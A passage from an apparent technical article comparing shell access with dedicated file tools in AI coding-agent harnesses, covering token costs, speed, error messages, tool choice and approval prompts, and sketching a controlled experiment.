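Fewer calls save money because the harness sends the whole conversation to the model again after each round of calls. Suppose a task starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and adds 30,000 tokens of commands and results. If the agent makes 60 equal calls one after another, the harness sends the model about 1.5 million tokens. If it does the same work in 40 larger calls, the total is about 1 million.

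Stronger models lose more when separate tools break up their work. Xu and colleagues estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 combined an average of 1.5 operations in each shell command, compared with 1.15 for Qwen. Shell commands can also filter results before the model sees them. In one of the benchmarks that Mak and colleagues used, tool calls and their results took a median of 9,000 tokens per task with a shell and 19,600 with dedicated tools.

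Using fewer tokens doesn't always make an agent faster. On that benchmark, both Opus and GPT-5.5 used fewer tokens with only a shell than with only dedicated tools. Opus was also faster with the shell, taking 3.0 minutes per task instead of 5.1, but GPT-5.5 was slower, taking 2.6 minutes instead of 1.8. In everyday use, waiting for a person or an automated reviewer to approve a shell command could outweigh these differences.

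Harness developers can reduce the number of rounds without using the shell. Fan and colleagues let the model request several searches and reads in one turn and ran up to eight at once. Developers can also let the model write a short program that can call only the approved tools. When Mak and colleagues tried this, Opus used 57% fewer tokens on one benchmark than with separate tool calls, and its score rose from 45% to 53%. In the other three tests, the score stayed about the same or fell slightly. The shell alone scored higher in all four tests.

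Letting agents write unrestricted programs also saves steps, but the programs are harder to check. Xu and colleagues found that agents working only by writing Python code took 28% to 40% fewer steps than agents with a shell, with similar success. A Python-only agent would need a sandbox or an automated reviewer to avoid frequent approval prompts.

### Errors and operating systems

A dedicated tool can return an error message that includes the model's next step. In the harness that Fan and colleagues built, a model that tries to read a folder as a file gets an error message naming the listing tool as the one to try. Shell programs also return errors, but their developers didn't write those messages for a particular agent's tools. None of these experiments measures the effect of better error messages alone.

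The published scores also don't measure the effect of differences between operating systems. File tools and Claude Code's bundled search programs both hide these differences from the model. The shell experiments ran in Unix-style environments, where the commands a model has learned usually work as expected, so the scores probably understate how much either one helps a developer on Windows or a Mac.

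### Which tool the model chooses

Models work best with tools that resemble the ones they were trained on. The harness in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) has fifteen tools, but a model typically gets only two of them, a shell and an editor. The editor is matched to the model, with OpenAI's `apply_patch` for GPT models and a string-replacement tool for Anthropic's models. Only a few models get separate tools for reading or searching files. A model may therefore not use a file tool that has an unfamiliar name or unusual fields, even if the tool works well.

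The tools an agent has also affect how often it uses the shell. *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents Through the Lens of Traceability* (2025) compared several agents, including MASAI, which has many specialised tools, and OpenHands, which has fewer. MASAI used its shell almost only to run Python files, while OpenHands used its shell more often, whichever model it ran on.

Offering a tool doesn't guarantee that the model will use it. Fan and colleagues told their models to prefer the dedicated tools for reading and searching files, but Mistral still sent 40.4% of its actions through the shell on SWE-bench and 71.9% on Terminal-Bench. These figures include test runs and other work that needs a shell, so the share of searches and reads that bypassed the file tools is unknown.

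The model can undo much of the file tools' benefit by using the shell instead. In the earlier session of 100 tool calls, the file tools reduced the prompts to 40, assuming the model used them for all 60 searches and reads. If it ran 24 of those through the shell, a harness without a command checker would prompt 64 times. A good checker would allow those 24 commands without prompting, so a developer who adds file tools still has reason to maintain the checker.

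### The missing comparison

No experiment cited here changes only the search and read tools of a strong coding model. Fan and colleagues also removed the editing tools, and Xu and colleagues added an edit tool along with the search tool.

A cleaner experiment would keep the model, shell, edit tool, safety checks and general instructions the same across three groups of runs. The first group would have no dedicated tools for finding or reading files. The second would have Glob, Grep and Read. The third would have the same tools, but the harness would also refuse simple shell searches and direct the model to those tools. Comparing the second and third groups would separate the quality of the tools from the model's tendency to use them.

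The researchers would record success, cost and time, and count how many tool calls would have prompted the user for approval under each permission system. They should repeat the runs on Windows and macOS, and with models from several companies.

Detecting a small difference in accuracy takes many attempts. If the agent solves about 70% of tasks, detecting a two-percentage-point change with 80% power takes roughly 8,200 independent attempts per group. Giving every group the same tasks would reduce that number. Differences in cost and in the number of approval prompts are probably larger, so a much smaller experiment could measure them.
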